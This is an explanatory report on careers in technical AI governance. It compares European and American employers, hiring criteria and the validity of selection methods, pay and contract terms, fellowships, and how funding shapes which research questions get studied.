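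Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, turned the proposal into 65 weighted criteria and applied them to the published safety policies, or frameworks, of 12 companies. For each of the 780 scores, they published the passages they relied on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company that disagrees can point to the exact judgment it thinks is wrong.

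Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 51 percent. This helps answer the complaint that the criteria are unrealistic, because at least one company has already written down each practice included in the 51 percent.

| Part of risk management | Best practices combined | Median company |
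|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as audits and who makes decisions | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment, meaning safeguards and monitoring | 54% | 21% |
| Identification of risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysis and evaluation, including how much risk is acceptable | 28% | 17% |

Governance has the largest gap, probably because companies can copy audits and risk officers from banks. Analysis is weak even when the best practices are combined. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and the draft European standard leaves each company to choose that level.

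Stelling and colleagues acknowledge most of the method's limits. They scored documents, so a careful company with a thin framework scores lower than a careless company with a well-written one. They mainly checked whether a commitment was present, and many scores required judgment. The benchmark came from SaferAI itself, and an aviation regulator or an AI company might have weighted the criteria differently.

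SaferAI released ratings of AI companies' risk management in July 2025. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that even companies known for promoting safety did badly. Companies' risk management frameworks were also gaining legal importance. The EU code requires signatories to submit frameworks that meet specified criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish theirs and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework.

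The California rule gives companies a reason to be vague, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to act "as appropriate." SaferAI's scoring discourages this by marking down vague commitments. Regulators could use the criteria to ask for specifics, although Stelling and colleagues don't name a regulator that has done so or a company that rewrote its framework because of a score.

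There is better evidence that a government values SaferAI's general approach. In October 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave it a contract worth £63,542.92 to review how the government's AI Security Institute assesses risk. The department invited no competing bids, and its *Justification* (2025) cites an "absence of competition for technical reasons." The notice doesn't mention SaferAI's ratings, so they may have had nothing to do with the award.

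### Pour Demain Europe

Pour Demain Europe works from Brussels and Switzerland. In August 2026 it advertised for a *(Senior) Advisor, AI Safety*, and candidates could choose a policy or research track. The policy adviser meets EU officials and drafts proposals, and must be based in Brussels. The research adviser studies topics such as technical standards, incident reporting and access for outside evaluators, and can live elsewhere but travels to Brussels regularly.

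Its main technical idea is "glass-box" evaluation. In a black-box test, an outside evaluator sends prompts to a model and reads the answers. An evaluator with deeper access might also examine the model's internal workings or learn how the company trained it, which could reveal why the model passed a test. Companies worry that this access would expose trade secrets, so a useful proposal has to specify who sees what and under which safeguards.

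Pour Demain Europe says it shaped the code's provisions on deeper access for evaluators, incident reporting and enforcement, and that its research and advocacy contributed to a hiring round for more than 40 posts at the AI Office. Many groups took part in drafting the code, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Still, the AI Office asked companies about independent external evaluations in its first requests for information, so the regulator does care about the subject Pour Demain Europe chose.

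Pour Demain Europe requires applicants for either track to have professional experience in AI safety or governance, familiarity with EU institutions and excellent English. German or French is a plus, and hands-on experience with model evaluations or standards is desirable for the research track. Applicants don't need a degree or programming skills. The organization can't sponsor visas.

The application takes five to ten minutes. One question is which organizations the applicant would fund with $1 million for AI governance. People who follow the field will have an answer ready, but an engineer from another industry may need more than ten minutes to learn which organizations exist.

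### Paris and Berlin

CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, puts more effort into public opinion and political debate. In a poll of French citizens it commissioned, 8 percent wanted to accelerate AI development and 42 percent wanted to pause or significantly slow it, according to CeSIA's *How to prevent AI's 2008 moment*. In spring 2026 it was hiring three people, including heads of policy analysis and communications. The head of policy analysis writes public analysis and private briefings and manages a small team. For this job, CeSIA wanted management experience and, ideally, solid past work on AI policy or safety. It did not require French, and staff could work from Paris or remotely within the EU or the UK.

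The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, just outside Paris, specializes in security and international coordination, according to makesense's *General-Purpose AI Policy Lab*. AI Safety Careers' job board, *AI Policy Jobs*, has listed a non-technical opening there for a chief of staff to manage operations and strategic projects.

The Berlin group interface studies both AI models and how people use them. Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Lena-Maria Böswald, a senior policy researcher at interface, told Joana Soares that a label doesn't show whether content is accurate or manipulative, and that AI messages can persuade people even when they know the source. Researchers could test this by showing people the same message with and without a label and measuring how much their opinions change. The work would need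 survey and statistical skills, but little engineering.

### Writing for a standards committee

The AI Standards Lab turns safety research into text that a standards committee can adopt. A standard has to state what a company must do and how an assessor would check it. In early 2024, the lab was looking for two or three research analysts to write such text full-time for 8 to 12 months, and wanted strong technical writers.

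*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists contributors from the Lab, SaferAI and The Future Society alongside people from Oxford, MIT and Berkeley. European nonprofits with few researchers can cover more topics through such collaborations, and university researchers get co-authors who know what the European committees are debating.

### Compared with American employers

European groups appear to be smaller than the main American think tanks. RAND's AI center has more than 75 people and CSET had more than 60 in 2024, while the European nonprofits have recently recruited for only a few jobs each.

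| Employer | Recent openings | Languages | Location and permission to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Standards researcher, governance researcher, research engineer, policy associate | French for an earlier head of policy | Based in Paris |
| Pour Demain Europe | Adviser, on a policy or research track | Excellent English; German or French a plus | Brussels, or regular travel there; no visa sponsorship |
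| CeSIA | Three posts, including heads of policy analysis and communications | French not needed for policy analysis | Paris, or remote within the EU or UK |

The European jobs involve more work on standards and legal compliance than the American ones. SaferAI hires people specifically to write standards, which none of the American think tanks described earlier did. RAND and IAPS work more on chips and export controls, which makes sense because American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips and the US government restricts their sale.

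European groups also seem to employ fewer engineers, though the evidence is thin. SaferAI sought a research engineer in 2026 and had earlier tried to raise money to hire two machine learning researchers, according to the funding platform Manifund. But the AI Office chose an American organization to lead its testing of models for weapons risks. London is an exception, since GovAI and Apollo Research both have technical staff there.

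None of these European groups mentions a security clearance, which some American employers require. Work authorization requirements can be just as restrictive, however. An American engineer without European residency could not take the Pour Demain Europe job, and a European without permission to work in the United States could not join CSET.

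## How much technical skill and which credentials the work requires

Employers of technical AI governance researchers agree that officials need technical advice but disagree about how technical the adviser has to be. 80,000 Hours thinks that a bachelor's degree in computer science and the ability to explain things are often enough. Others want people who have built or tested the kind of system a rule covers, because a weak technical team can produce a policy that sounds right but fails.

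One argument for modest credentials is that most decision-makers are generalists who want to know what a limit on computing power would mean in practice. A leading chip engineer is little use to a senator's aide who can't follow the explanation. 80,000 Hours also believes there are far more open posts than qualified people, so an employer that insisted on long technical careers would leave work undone. Much of the work isn't engineering. MIRI tells applicants for its technical governance job that most days consist of reading, writing and meetings.

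RAND's May 2026 job posting for an Associate AI Security Resident required experience in security, software, firmware or hardware engineering, experience managing technical teams, and skill in a common programming language. Part of the job is building software to test what AI models can do in a cyberattack.

The argument for hiring experienced engineers is that generalists rarely catch technical mistakes. In 2022, a good explainer would have described the chip limit clearly without noticing that it was wrong. An engineer who had trained large models across many chips might have known how to manage with less data exchange between them, and objected. 80,000 Hours uses this episode to recommend the career, but it supports the case for hiring experienced engineers at least as strongly as the case for hiring generalists. In model testing, too, an inexperienced tester who fails to draw out a model's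 abilities may report that it is safe.

Tim Fist, who leads an AI policy program at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has the background that people with this view favor. He spent four years as a machine learning engineer and led a strategy team at an AI hardware company before moving into policy, according to the Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *Tim Fist*.

The work on locating chips, which Reuel and colleagues would give to hardware engineers and cryptographers, offers some support to both sides. In 2025, IAPS's *Compute Policy* presented Onni Aarne and Asher Brass as experts on the subject. Aarne has degrees in computer science and data science. Brass studied political science and international relations, but had led a cyber analysis team at a company that secures medical devices. Their institute's idea reached Congress without a chip designer's name attached. But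 the main dispute is over whether existing chips could run the system without a redesign, which a chip designer would know.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly describe different jobs. The claim about modest credentials fits advisers better than researchers. 80,000 Hours itself writes that technical governance research needs many of the same skills as AI safety research, where the bar is high. FAR.AI, for example, asks its research scientists for a PhD or several years of research experience in machine learning or a similar field.

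People still disagree about whether every researcher needs deep expertise or whether one expert can check a whole team's work. RAND and CSET are large enough to pair specialists with generalists. MIRI's governance team had three researchers in May 2026, too few for a specialist in each of its subjects.

### Requirements side by side

| Job | Minimum education | Test or sample of work | Experience | Nationality and visas |
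|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI research scholar, 2026 | None | Reasoning test, one or two paid work tests | No minimum | Sponsors UK visas; US visas only in exceptional cases |
| IAPS frontier security, 2026 | None named | Possibly a paid skills test | No minimum | Can hire in most countries |
| IAPS compute policy, 2025 | None named | Written task | 1 year, or 5 for senior posts | Can hire in most countries; some help with US and UK visas |
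| MIRI technical governance researcher | None | None named | AI safety background preferred | May sponsor very promising candidates |
| RAND technical research scientist, November 2025 | Bachelor's | Writing sample; code optional | 1 year with a bachelor's | US citizenship preferred |
| RAND AI policy resident, April 2026 | Bachelor's | Writing sample | 5 years with a bachelor's, 3 with a master's | Clearance preferred |
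| RAND AI security resident, May 2026 | Bachelor's | Writing or code sample | Engineering and technical management; 1 year of AI work with a bachelor's | Clearance preferred; may support US visas |
| CSET data research analyst, 2025 | Bachelor's | Writing and code samples | 3–5 years | Must be able to work in the US without sponsorship |

The education column doesn't reliably show how technical a job is. RAND's security residents may have degrees in political science or international relations, as long as they also have engineering experience. Only CSET's data job requires every applicant to submit code, although RAND required it for its 2025 evaluations researcher job. If AI systems take over routine programming, as RAND hopes its AI analysts will, finding errors in code may matter more than writing it.

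For foreign applicants, the last column can matter more than the others. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, requires the right to work in the United States but only prefers technical education or experience, according to CNAS's *Fellow / Senior Fellow, Technology and National Security Program*. An engineer with ten years in Taiwanese chip manufacturing could not take that job without the right to work in the US.

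### Who has the jobs

MIRI and IAPS publish biographies of people they have hired. The small sample below covers eight people listed on IAPS's compute policy page on June 23, 2026, and the three current researchers listed on MIRI's technical governance page on May 6, 2026. Each person appears once under education and once under previous work.

| | IAPS compute policy | MIRI technical governance |
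|---|---|---|
| **Highest degree listed** | | |
| Research doctorate | 0 | 0 |
| Law degree | 1 | 0 |
| Master's | 2 | 1 |
| Bachelor's | 1 | 2 |
| None listed | 4 | 0 |
| **Main previous work listed** | | |
| Government | 4 | 0 |
| Programming or game design | 1 | 1 |
| Policy research or industry analysis | 2 | 0 |
| AI safety research or training programs | 1 | 2 |

Seven of the eleven list a degree. Three studied computing, and the others studied physics, psychology, law and symbolic systems, a Stanford subject that combines computing with the study of mind and language. The remaining four list no degree but probably have one. One of them ran AI policy at the UK Treasury and may have thought that job more worth mentioning.

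The count is consistent with the two employers' job advertisements, neither of which requires a degree. Nobody in the sample lists a doctorate in science or engineering. Dave Banerjee's career so far is the kind that 80,000 Hours describes. He has a bachelor's in computer science and completed several training programs. He was listed as a research associate on the June page and as a researcher on IAPS's November 21 list.

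None of the eleven mentions having designed chips or worked for an AI developer. IAPS says it prefers candidates with chip experience, so either few of them applied or it liked others better. Two members of its compute team came from the Bureau of Industry and Security and have practical knowledge of how the agency makes and applies export rules.

The count excludes Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's former research lead. She fit the builder's profile more closely, having done graduate study in machine learning for robotics and helped develop activation steering, which changes a model's behavior by altering its internal signals.

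Five of the eleven had been through a fellowship or training program in AI safety or governance. Such a program seems to work as a credential for people without an advanced degree, and engineers from industry are unlikely to have done one.

GovAI's staff page gives only names and titles, so it can't be included in the count. Individual profiles suggest a wide range of academic backgrounds. According to their GovAI profiles, Liam Patell, a former research scholar on US AI policy, has a graduate degree in philosophy, and Will Taylor, a research manager, studied physics and chemistry.

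### What tests and interviews predict

Employers that don't require a degree have to judge ability in some other way. The best evidence on how to do this comes from *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which reanalyzed decades of research on hiring methods. It rated each method by its validity, the correlation between people's scores and their performance at work. A validity of 0 means the scores don't predict performance at all, and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

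They found that earlier summaries had set many of the figures too high. Researchers can measure job performance only among people who have the job. If an employer chose those people by their test scores, their scores will be fairly similar, which hides part of the link between scores and performance. Statisticians correct for this, and when an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test, the correction raises the observed correlation by 67 percent.

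But about 80 percent of the studies tested existing employees, whom employers had chosen by other means, so the range of their scores had hardly narrowed. The right correction for these studies was generally below 10 percent. Earlier researchers had often applied the large correction to all studies.

The figures below come from Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. The last column converts each correlation *r* into the chance that the better scorer of two random applicants would also do the job better. The formula, ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, assumes that scores and performance are normally distributed.

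| Method | Average validity | Validity to expect in at least 9 settings out of 10 | Chance that the better scorer is the better worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (planned questions, the same for everyone) | 0.42 | 0.18 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 0.23 | 63% |
| Work sample test | 0.33 | 0.21 | 61% |
| General reasoning test | 0.31 | 0.13 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | −0.01 | 56% |
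| Years of experience | 0.07 | −0.07 | 52% |

Structured interviews predict job performance best on average, but their accuracy varies more between settings than that of work samples. An employer that hires twice a year has reason to value the consistency of work samples. No single method is very accurate, so it makes sense to combine several, as GovAI does. Sackett and colleagues calculated an average validity of 0.47 across all combinations of five common methods, including each method alone.

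The order of GovAI's stages is harder to defend. Its reasoning test comes before the work test, so GovAI uses a weaker predictor to choose who takes a stronger one. A newer estimate of reasoning tests' validity is 0.23. The old figure was 0.51, but Sackett (2023) notes that the correlation before corrections was 0.28. Reasoning tests also have the largest average gap between white and Black test takers of the methods in the table, at 0.79 standard deviations, compared with 0.67 for work samples and 0.23 for structured interviews. In GovAI's favor, a reasoning test is cheap to mark, and paying every applicant to take a work test would be expensive.

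RAND requires a certain number of years of experience, but years of experience are the weakest predictor of job performance in Sackett and colleagues' table. RAND could reply that it uses years only to set a minimum, and that people probably learn more in their first three years in a job than in their eleventh to thirteenth. The table has no figure for academic degrees, so it can't show whether RAND is right to accept a PhD in place of several years of work.

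These findings apply only partly to research, because they concern overall performance across many kinds of job. A manager can rate a researcher's reliability after a year, but the researcher's best paper may not influence a rule until much later. Sackett and colleagues also warn that work samples and knowledge tests don't suit jobs that people learn after being hired, which include many junior research posts. They couldn't tell whether structured interviews work equally well for beginners.

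The samples that employers collect also often differ from the ones in these studies. In a work sample test, every applicant does the same task, but RAND and CSET let applicants choose a past paper, which a supervisor may have improved. An AI model could now do much of a remote test like GovAI's, a problem the older studies don't address.

The most useful lesson from personnel psychologists for this field may be that tests built for a particular job tend to predict performance better than general ones. Hough and Oswald point out in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence* that this contradicts what the profession had long believed. An employer could give candidates a draft rule that regulates chips above a certain threshold, ask how a manufacturer would get around it, and then ask for a one-page explanation for an official. The exercise would test both the technical judgment valued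 by one side of the dispute and the clarity valued by the other.

### Recruiting through networks

GovAI calls recommendations from its network "one of our best routes to strong candidates". It has a form for submitting names, and its staff contact the people recommended and encourage them to apply. In September 2026, IAPS asked readers to send its frontier security advertisement directly to strong candidates and not to post it publicly. For its 2026 communications jobs, MIRI first asked its existing network for names and planned a bigger push on sites such as LinkedIn from January.

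Closed recruitment is fast. IAPS, which had at most two posts to fill, set a deadline of September 20 and hoped to decide by early October. In its open round the year before, it had aimed to finish each of four stages within two weeks, which could take about two months in total. A closed round also brings in fewer applications, which helps a small institute, where researchers with other work often have to read them.

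Recommendations can also give employers information that an interview can't. Someone who has supervised a candidate for three months knows whether that person finishes projects and how they take criticism.

Closed rounds narrow the pool of candidates, because people mostly recommend those they have worked with. Former fellows will easily hear about a closed round, but an engineer at a chip company seldom will. IAPS's rule against asking to meet the people hiring can't make up for this, because most people need a contact just to hear about the job. IAPS didn't say it would turn away someone who found the page on their own.

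Several people in the sample had earlier ties to their employer or a closely related organization. Like Banerjee, his colleague Hamish Low had completed both the IAPS fellowship and GovAI's summer fellowship. Aarne came from Rethink Priorities, which launched IAPS. According to GovAI's *Michael Bennett*, a research manager there who had spent a decade as a political philosopher was a GovAI fellow earlier in 2026. These ties don't prove that anyone got a job through a recommendation, and all four may have been the best candidates.

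A closed hiring round is most harmful to an employer that wants people who have built systems, because most of those people work in industry. GovAI's approach seems better for most hiring, because recommended candidates go through the same tests as everyone else. However, GovAI gives no figures showing that recommended candidates do better, and some of their success may come from being encouraged to apply.

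### Evidence that would settle the dispute

80,000 Hours relies largely on expert interviews, and the chip episode is a single case. In a stronger study, independent engineers could check a hundred published policy proposals on chips and model testing for technical errors without knowing who wrote them. Other researchers would record whether each team included someone who had built or tested such systems. If teams without such a person made serious errors far more often, employers would have good reason to insist on one.

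The study would also have to measure how clearly the proposals are explained, perhaps by having officials read a sample and say in their own words what each one recommends. If errors were rare in every kind of team but officials often misunderstood the proposals, 80,000 Hours would have the better argument.

Employers could also record applicants' scores at each stage and compare them with later ratings from people who hadn't seen the scores. An employer would need data on about 70 hires to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a correlation of 0.33 at the usual 5 percent significance level. GovAI took on 11 research scholars in 2025, and at that rate it would need more than six years. Several employers using the same test could finish sooner. Employers would also have to hire some people with mediocre scores to find out how well such people do.

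## Pay, contract length and fellowships

New hires often get contracts of only a year or two. Their pay can be a third of what an AI company offers a newcomer with machine learning skills. Many have already spent a few months on a fellowship, which some employers use as a long trial.

### Advertised pay

| Job | Date | Yearly pay | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS researcher | September 2026 | $71,000–100,000 | One year, may become permanent |
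| IAPS senior researcher | September 2026 | $101,000–200,000 | One year, may become permanent |
| RAND research scientist, associate grade | November 2025 | $88,000–102,300 | One year, renewable up to three |
| RAND research scientist, specialist grade | November 2025 | $116,600–128,000 | One year, renewable up to three |
| RAND research scientist, expert grade | November 2025 | $130,900–145,200 | One year, renewable up to three |
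| CSET research fellow | 2026 | $100,000–130,000 | No end date stated |
| CSET senior fellow | 2026 | $160,000–190,000 | No end date stated |
| GovAI research scholar, Washington | 2026 | $100,000–150,000 | 12 months, not renewable |
| GovAI research scholar, London | 2026 | £75,000–95,000 | 12 months, not renewable |
| GovAI research fellow, Washington | 2026 | $134,500–170,000 | Two years, renewable |
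| GovAI research fellow, London | 2026 | £84,000–103,500 | Two years, renewable |
| MIRI technical governance researcher | Undated | $120,000–200,000 | No end date stated |
| MIRI policy specialist, Washington | Undated | $100,000–300,000 | No end date stated |

The table includes no federally funded research center, and its only European jobs are GovAI's in London. GovAI pays less there than in Washington. At the exchange rate in its fellowship advertisement, about $1.30 to the pound, its best-paid London fellows earn roughly what its lowest-paid Washington fellows do.

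CSET is also in Washington, but its research fellows earn at most about $130,000, which is less than GovAI usually pays any fellow there. Lower hiring standards probably don't explain the difference, since CSET requires a graduate degree and three years of experience. GovAI may have to pay more because its contracts end after two years unless it renews them. RAND doesn't fit that explanation, because its scientists have one-year terms but only the highest grade reaches GovAI's range for Washington fellows.

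Some of the pay ranges are too wide to be of much use to applicants. MIRI says its range is wide because candidates may differ greatly in skills and experience. IAPS sets pay by experience and location, adding 10 percent in Washington and San Francisco and 5 percent in London. GovAI may pay above its usual range if the salary would otherwise stop a candidate from accepting. It also contributes 10 percent to employees' pensions and gives fellows a yearly childcare budget of £5,000.

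### The gap with AI companies

The pay gap is widest for people who can build AI models. OpenAI's advertisement for an early-career *Research Scientist / Research Engineer* in San Francisco lists a salary of $295,000. A RAND research scientist at the associate grade earns at most $102,300. A newcomer who chose RAND would give up at least $192,700 a year, almost two-thirds of the OpenAI salary.

The two jobs need different skills, and many people who could write a good report on export controls could not get OpenAI's AI research job. But RAND prefers candidates who have worked on AI models or at leading AI companies, and they would give up the most pay by joining.

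The gap is smaller for senior policy jobs, probably because AI companies compete harder for people who can improve their models than for people who understand government. OpenAI's *Senior Technical Advisor, National Security Policy, Global Affairs* (2026) offers $136,800 to $325,000 plus equity, compared with $160,000 to $190,000 for a senior fellow at CSET. The midpoints, $230,900 and $175,000, differ by $55,900, or about a third of the CSET salary. Not counting equity, OpenAI pays $135,000 more at the top of the range, but CSET pays more at the bottom.

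Nonprofits also pay more when they need the companies' kind of engineer. METR has offered research engineers and scientists $158,000 to $276,000.

Some company jobs are close to technical governance. OpenAI's *Research Program Manager* offers $239,000 to $328,000 plus equity. The company uses the same job title on its Governance team, which draws on technical evidence and policy to help it handle new risks, according to OpenAI's *Research Program Manager, Governance*. If that job pays a similar amount, its minimum salary would exceed the top of every range in the table except that of MIRI's policy specialist.

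Think tank experience also counts toward some company jobs. Anthropic asks candidates for an analyst post at its institute to have at least seven years of technical policy research, think tank work or applied research in a relevant field. A researcher who spends those years at CSET or RAND becomes a stronger candidate for a job at a company that may well pay more.

### Why the contracts are short

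RAND says it makes one-year appointments "to create the urgency needed to drive ambitious change". It may renew them for up to three years in total, with a chance of longer employment afterward. Urgency makes some sense in a field where a chip rule can be out of date within a year. But short terms discourage long studies, as they do at universities, and a researcher who expects a renewal has less reason to hurry.

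IAPS decides whether to make a one-year job permanent based on the researcher's performance and its own needs. The year serves as a trial, which is useful because interviews and work tests predict performance only moderately well. IAPS can also change its research priorities without having to keep staff it no longer needs. Exceptional candidates can negotiate a permanent contract from the start, so IAPS evidently expects some good people to refuse a temporary one.

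GovAI's scholar positions last one year, which fits its aim of sending people on to other institutions. Scholars can apply for a job as a fellow when the year ends.

Short contracts have drawbacks for staff. At IAPS, only permanent employees qualify for parental leave, which combines six to nine months of paid and unpaid leave. Temporary staff there receive $670 for equipment, compared with $2,000 for permanent staff. A scholar who moves to London for GovAI may have to move again a year later, and one from abroad may need a new employer to sponsor a visa.

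Lower pay and short contracts are easiest to accept for people with savings, few dependents or a partner with a steady income. An experienced engineer with a mortgage and two children might accept lower pay but not having to look for work again within a year. Employers that want people who have built AI systems or chips may therefore lose more candidates to short contracts than they realize.

### RAND's layoffs in October 2025

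Employers can also cut jobs before a contract ends. RAND laid off 192 people worldwide in October 2025, the month it formed CAST, according to *RAND Lays Off Local Workers* (Casuso, 2025). Of these, 73 worked at its Santa Monica headquarters, which had about 800 employees. They held 43 job titles and included seven policy analysts, five policy researchers, five behavioral or social scientists and three engineers.

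A RAND spokesman called the decision "difficult but necessary" and said RAND was returning to the staffing levels of a few years earlier. RAND gave no public reason for the cut. Lost federal work is one possibility, since governments sponsor much of RAND's research. CAST continued to recruit in 2026.

### Fellowships as a way in

MIRI says one of the main goals of its eight-week fellowship is to find full-time staff. It pays fellows $1,200 a week, or $9,600 in total. Fellows choose a project during the first week, which they spend in Berkeley with flights and housing paid for by MIRI. They work on the project for the other seven weeks with guidance from the Technical Governance Team, and can do so remotely.

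IAPS's three-month fellowship offered $15,000 to fellows and $22,000 to senior fellows for summer 2026. The stipends rise to $18,000 and $24,000 for the round starting in February 2027, with another $3,000 for fellows based in Washington or London, according to IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*. The $18,000 stipend works out at $1,500 a week, or $78,000 a year, which is within the range IAPS pays its researchers.

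IAPS doesn't expect fellows to have technical expertise. On the research track, a fellow investigates one question with a supervisor and aims to publish the result. The applied track suits people who want to use existing skills in policy work, for example by running workshops or helping to assess grant applications. More than half of the fellows in the previous cohort stayed for an extra 4 to 12 weeks.

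GovAI's program also lasts three months, and participants choose their own research project. In its annual report, GovAI (2026) counts 81 fellows in 2025, more than twice as many as the year before, although the director's opening note gives 74. GovAI planned to host about 100 in 2026 and to try an applied track in London for people with experience in areas such as communications, operations and fundraising. Its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* is open to people starting out and to professionals moving from related fields.

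RAND's fellowship is usually longer. A machine-written summary of RAND's advertisement describes six-month posts, renewable for up to three years, for people from undergraduates to mid-career professionals. US fellows get $40,000 to $200,000, presumably at a yearly rate. Applicants must be able to obtain a security clearance, whereas for most of its staff jobs RAND only prefers this. A foreign researcher could therefore be eligible for a research scientist job but not for the fellowship.

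Fellowships of a few months are hard to combine with an existing job. MIRI expects 40 hours a week, and IAPS offers part-time places only to exceptional candidates. Someone who leaves a permanent job for either program has no guarantee of a job afterward.

### 29 places for more than 5,600 applicants

IAPS (2025) says it chose its 2025 cohort of 29 from more than 5,600 applicants, accepting about 1 in 190. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025, about 220 for each fellow it hosted, though some people may have applied more than once.

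These ratios seem to contradict 80,000 Hours' claim that the field has far more open posts than qualified people. Garfinkel, GovAI's director, also writes that expertise is scarce in key institutions, especially government bodies. But if even 5 percent of the IAPS applicants were qualified, about 280 people competed for 29 places.

However, the number of applicants mainly measures interest. Tech Policy Press, which funds reporting and analysis on technology and democracy, chose 10 fellows from more than 2,200 applications for 2026. That ratio is almost the same as GovAI's, although its program is not technical. Short funded posts in a popular subject probably attract many applicants whether or not the field lacks experts.

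A person can also qualify for a fellowship without being ready for a job. IAPS requires no technical background or policy experience of its fellows, while RAND wanted its research lead in AI cyber testing to have years of technical and management experience. There can easily be too few people who could fill the RAND post even when there are too many beginners.

Beginners also compete with experienced people for fellowships. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists 28 people, ten of them senior fellows. One senior fellow, Yvette Bourcicot, helped run personnel policy for 1.4 million US Army soldiers and civilians. The list also includes a second-year undergraduate. At least six of the 27 people in IAPS's *2025 AI Policy Fellows* had already done another fellowship or training program in AI safety, governance or advocacy, so some people enter the field through a series of short posts.

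The shortage may partly be a shortage of supervisors. Each IAPS fellow meets weekly with an expert mentor and an IAPS manager, and mentors can refuse a match. IAPS planned up to 45 places for spring 2027, an increase of up to half, so it probably had to turn away some good applicants before. If so, paying experienced researchers to supervise more fellows would help the field more than attracting another thousand applicants.

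### Where fellows went

IAPS published the next steps of all 12 fellows in its first cohort, which finished in October 2024.

| Next step | Fellows |
|---|---|
| Job at The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit | 3 |
| Job at GovAI | 1 |
| Job at Microsoft | 1 |
| Job at the AI Futures Project, after finishing a master's degree | 1 |
| RAND fellowship, alongside a doctorate | 1 |
| Research affiliations or non-resident posts | 2 |
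| Stayed with an existing employer | 2 |
| Looking for a role in UK AI policy | 1 |

All three who joined The Future Society had worked with it during the fellowship, so it had seen their work before hiring them. None of the 12 took a full-time job at IAPS, though one became a part-time adviser. In the next cohort, Dave Banerjee, Hamish Low and Brianna Rosen all joined the IAPS staff. Rosen already had long experience in government, so the fellowship was not her entry into policy work.

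About 60 percent of GovAI's former fellows are in a longer-term AI governance role a year after finishing. If the 81 fellows of 2025 follow the same pattern, about 49 of them will be in such a role a year after they finish. Most other former fellows are in graduate school, temporary jobs or other fields, including AI safety more broadly. Recent fellows have gone to the UK's AI Security Institute, to think tanks such as the Foundation for American Innovation, and to Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

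These are good results for a three-month program, but GovAI accepts so few applicants that many of its fellows might have found jobs anyway. It has built a database of its alumni's careers and could add the applicants who narrowly missed a place. If they did nearly as well, the fellowship would mainly be selecting people who were going to succeed anyway, and rejected applicants would have less reason to worry.

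## How funding affects which technical questions are studied

Funding for technical governance jobs also affects what researchers study. A client can commission a study, and a funder can publish a call for proposals on a subject. An organization can choose a topic because it expects someone to fund the work. A funder can also look for researchers who share its priorities and pay for work they already wanted to do.

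Researchers who answer a commission or a call for proposals might otherwise have studied something else, as might those whose director chooses topics by guessing what donors want. Researchers hired for their existing interests study what they would have chosen anyway, but the funder still helped determine that they were hired instead of people with other interests.

### RAND's clients and donors

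RAND took in $469.7 million in fiscal 2025, according to its *How We're Funded*. US federal agencies supplied about 71 percent of it, contributions and foundations about 19 percent ($91.4 million), and private companies less than 1 percent.

These shares cover all of RAND, including its work on health care and education. Donors support much of the research at CAST, its AI center, but RAND gives no separate figures for the center. If each of CAST's roughly 75 staff cost $250,000 a year including overhead, the center would cost about $19 million, or 4 percent of RAND's revenue. Even if donors paid for all of it, RAND's overall figures would still show mostly government funding.

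RAND says it uses philanthropy for questions that may be "too big, too complex, or too new" for its clients. Its list of clients whose projects active in fiscal 2025 totaled at least $100,000 gives this some support. The only Commerce Department agency on the list is the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, not the Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the chip export rules. Donors therefore probably paid for much of RAND's research on those rules, although a State Department office for emerging technology is on the list and may have paid for some.

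Contributions to RAND rose from $32.7 million in fiscal 2024 to $96.7 million in fiscal 2025, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements*. RAND's funding page lists only $59.2 million for 2025, probably because the audited accounts count a multi-year promise in the year the donor makes it. One unnamed donor accounted for roughly $35 million, or about 68 percent, of the money promised but not yet paid.

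About three-quarters of the 2025 contributions came with donor restrictions. Donors did not necessarily choose the topics, because a restriction can limit when RAND spends the money or what it spends it on.

The accounts also help explain RAND's layoffs in October 2025. Contracts and grants brought in about $426 million in both fiscal years, while total spending rose by $80 million to $544 million. These figures would not reflect federal work that RAND lost after September 2025.

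### Questions that clients commission

Funders' influence is easiest to see in commissioned research. RAND's contracts specify the work, its schedule, and when the final report is due. In both SaferAI's review for the British government and the EU AI Office's project on weapons risks, officials chose the question and left much of the method to the researchers.

MITRE's health care center shrank in fiscal 2025 because its clients' priorities changed, not because its engineers lost interest in the subject.

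A client can even pay a research organization to draw up the list of questions to study. In June 2022 the Department of Homeland Security awarded RAND a contract, without competition, to develop a research agenda on misinformation. Senator Ted Cruz cited the contract in a letter to RAND that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published.

Agencies usually commission a study only after they notice a problem. Officials who believed the 2022 bandwidth limit on chips worked had little reason to test it. This is the best argument for philanthropic funding of technical governance research, since a donor can pay someone to check a rule that officials consider finished.

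### Calls for proposals

Coefficient Giving has published a call for AI governance projects, according to a machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki. The summary lists the call's subjects as policy, coordination and oversight, which would cover nearly all of the field. A call this broad encourages people to work on AI governance but does little to steer them toward a particular question.

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, has run a narrower program, which put $10 million into foundational research on AI safety and made 27 grants in 2025. A computer scientist who wanted a grant might have changed an experiment or described the same experiment in terms of safety. Outsiders can't tell which from the published grants without knowing what the scientist had planned before reading the call for proposals.

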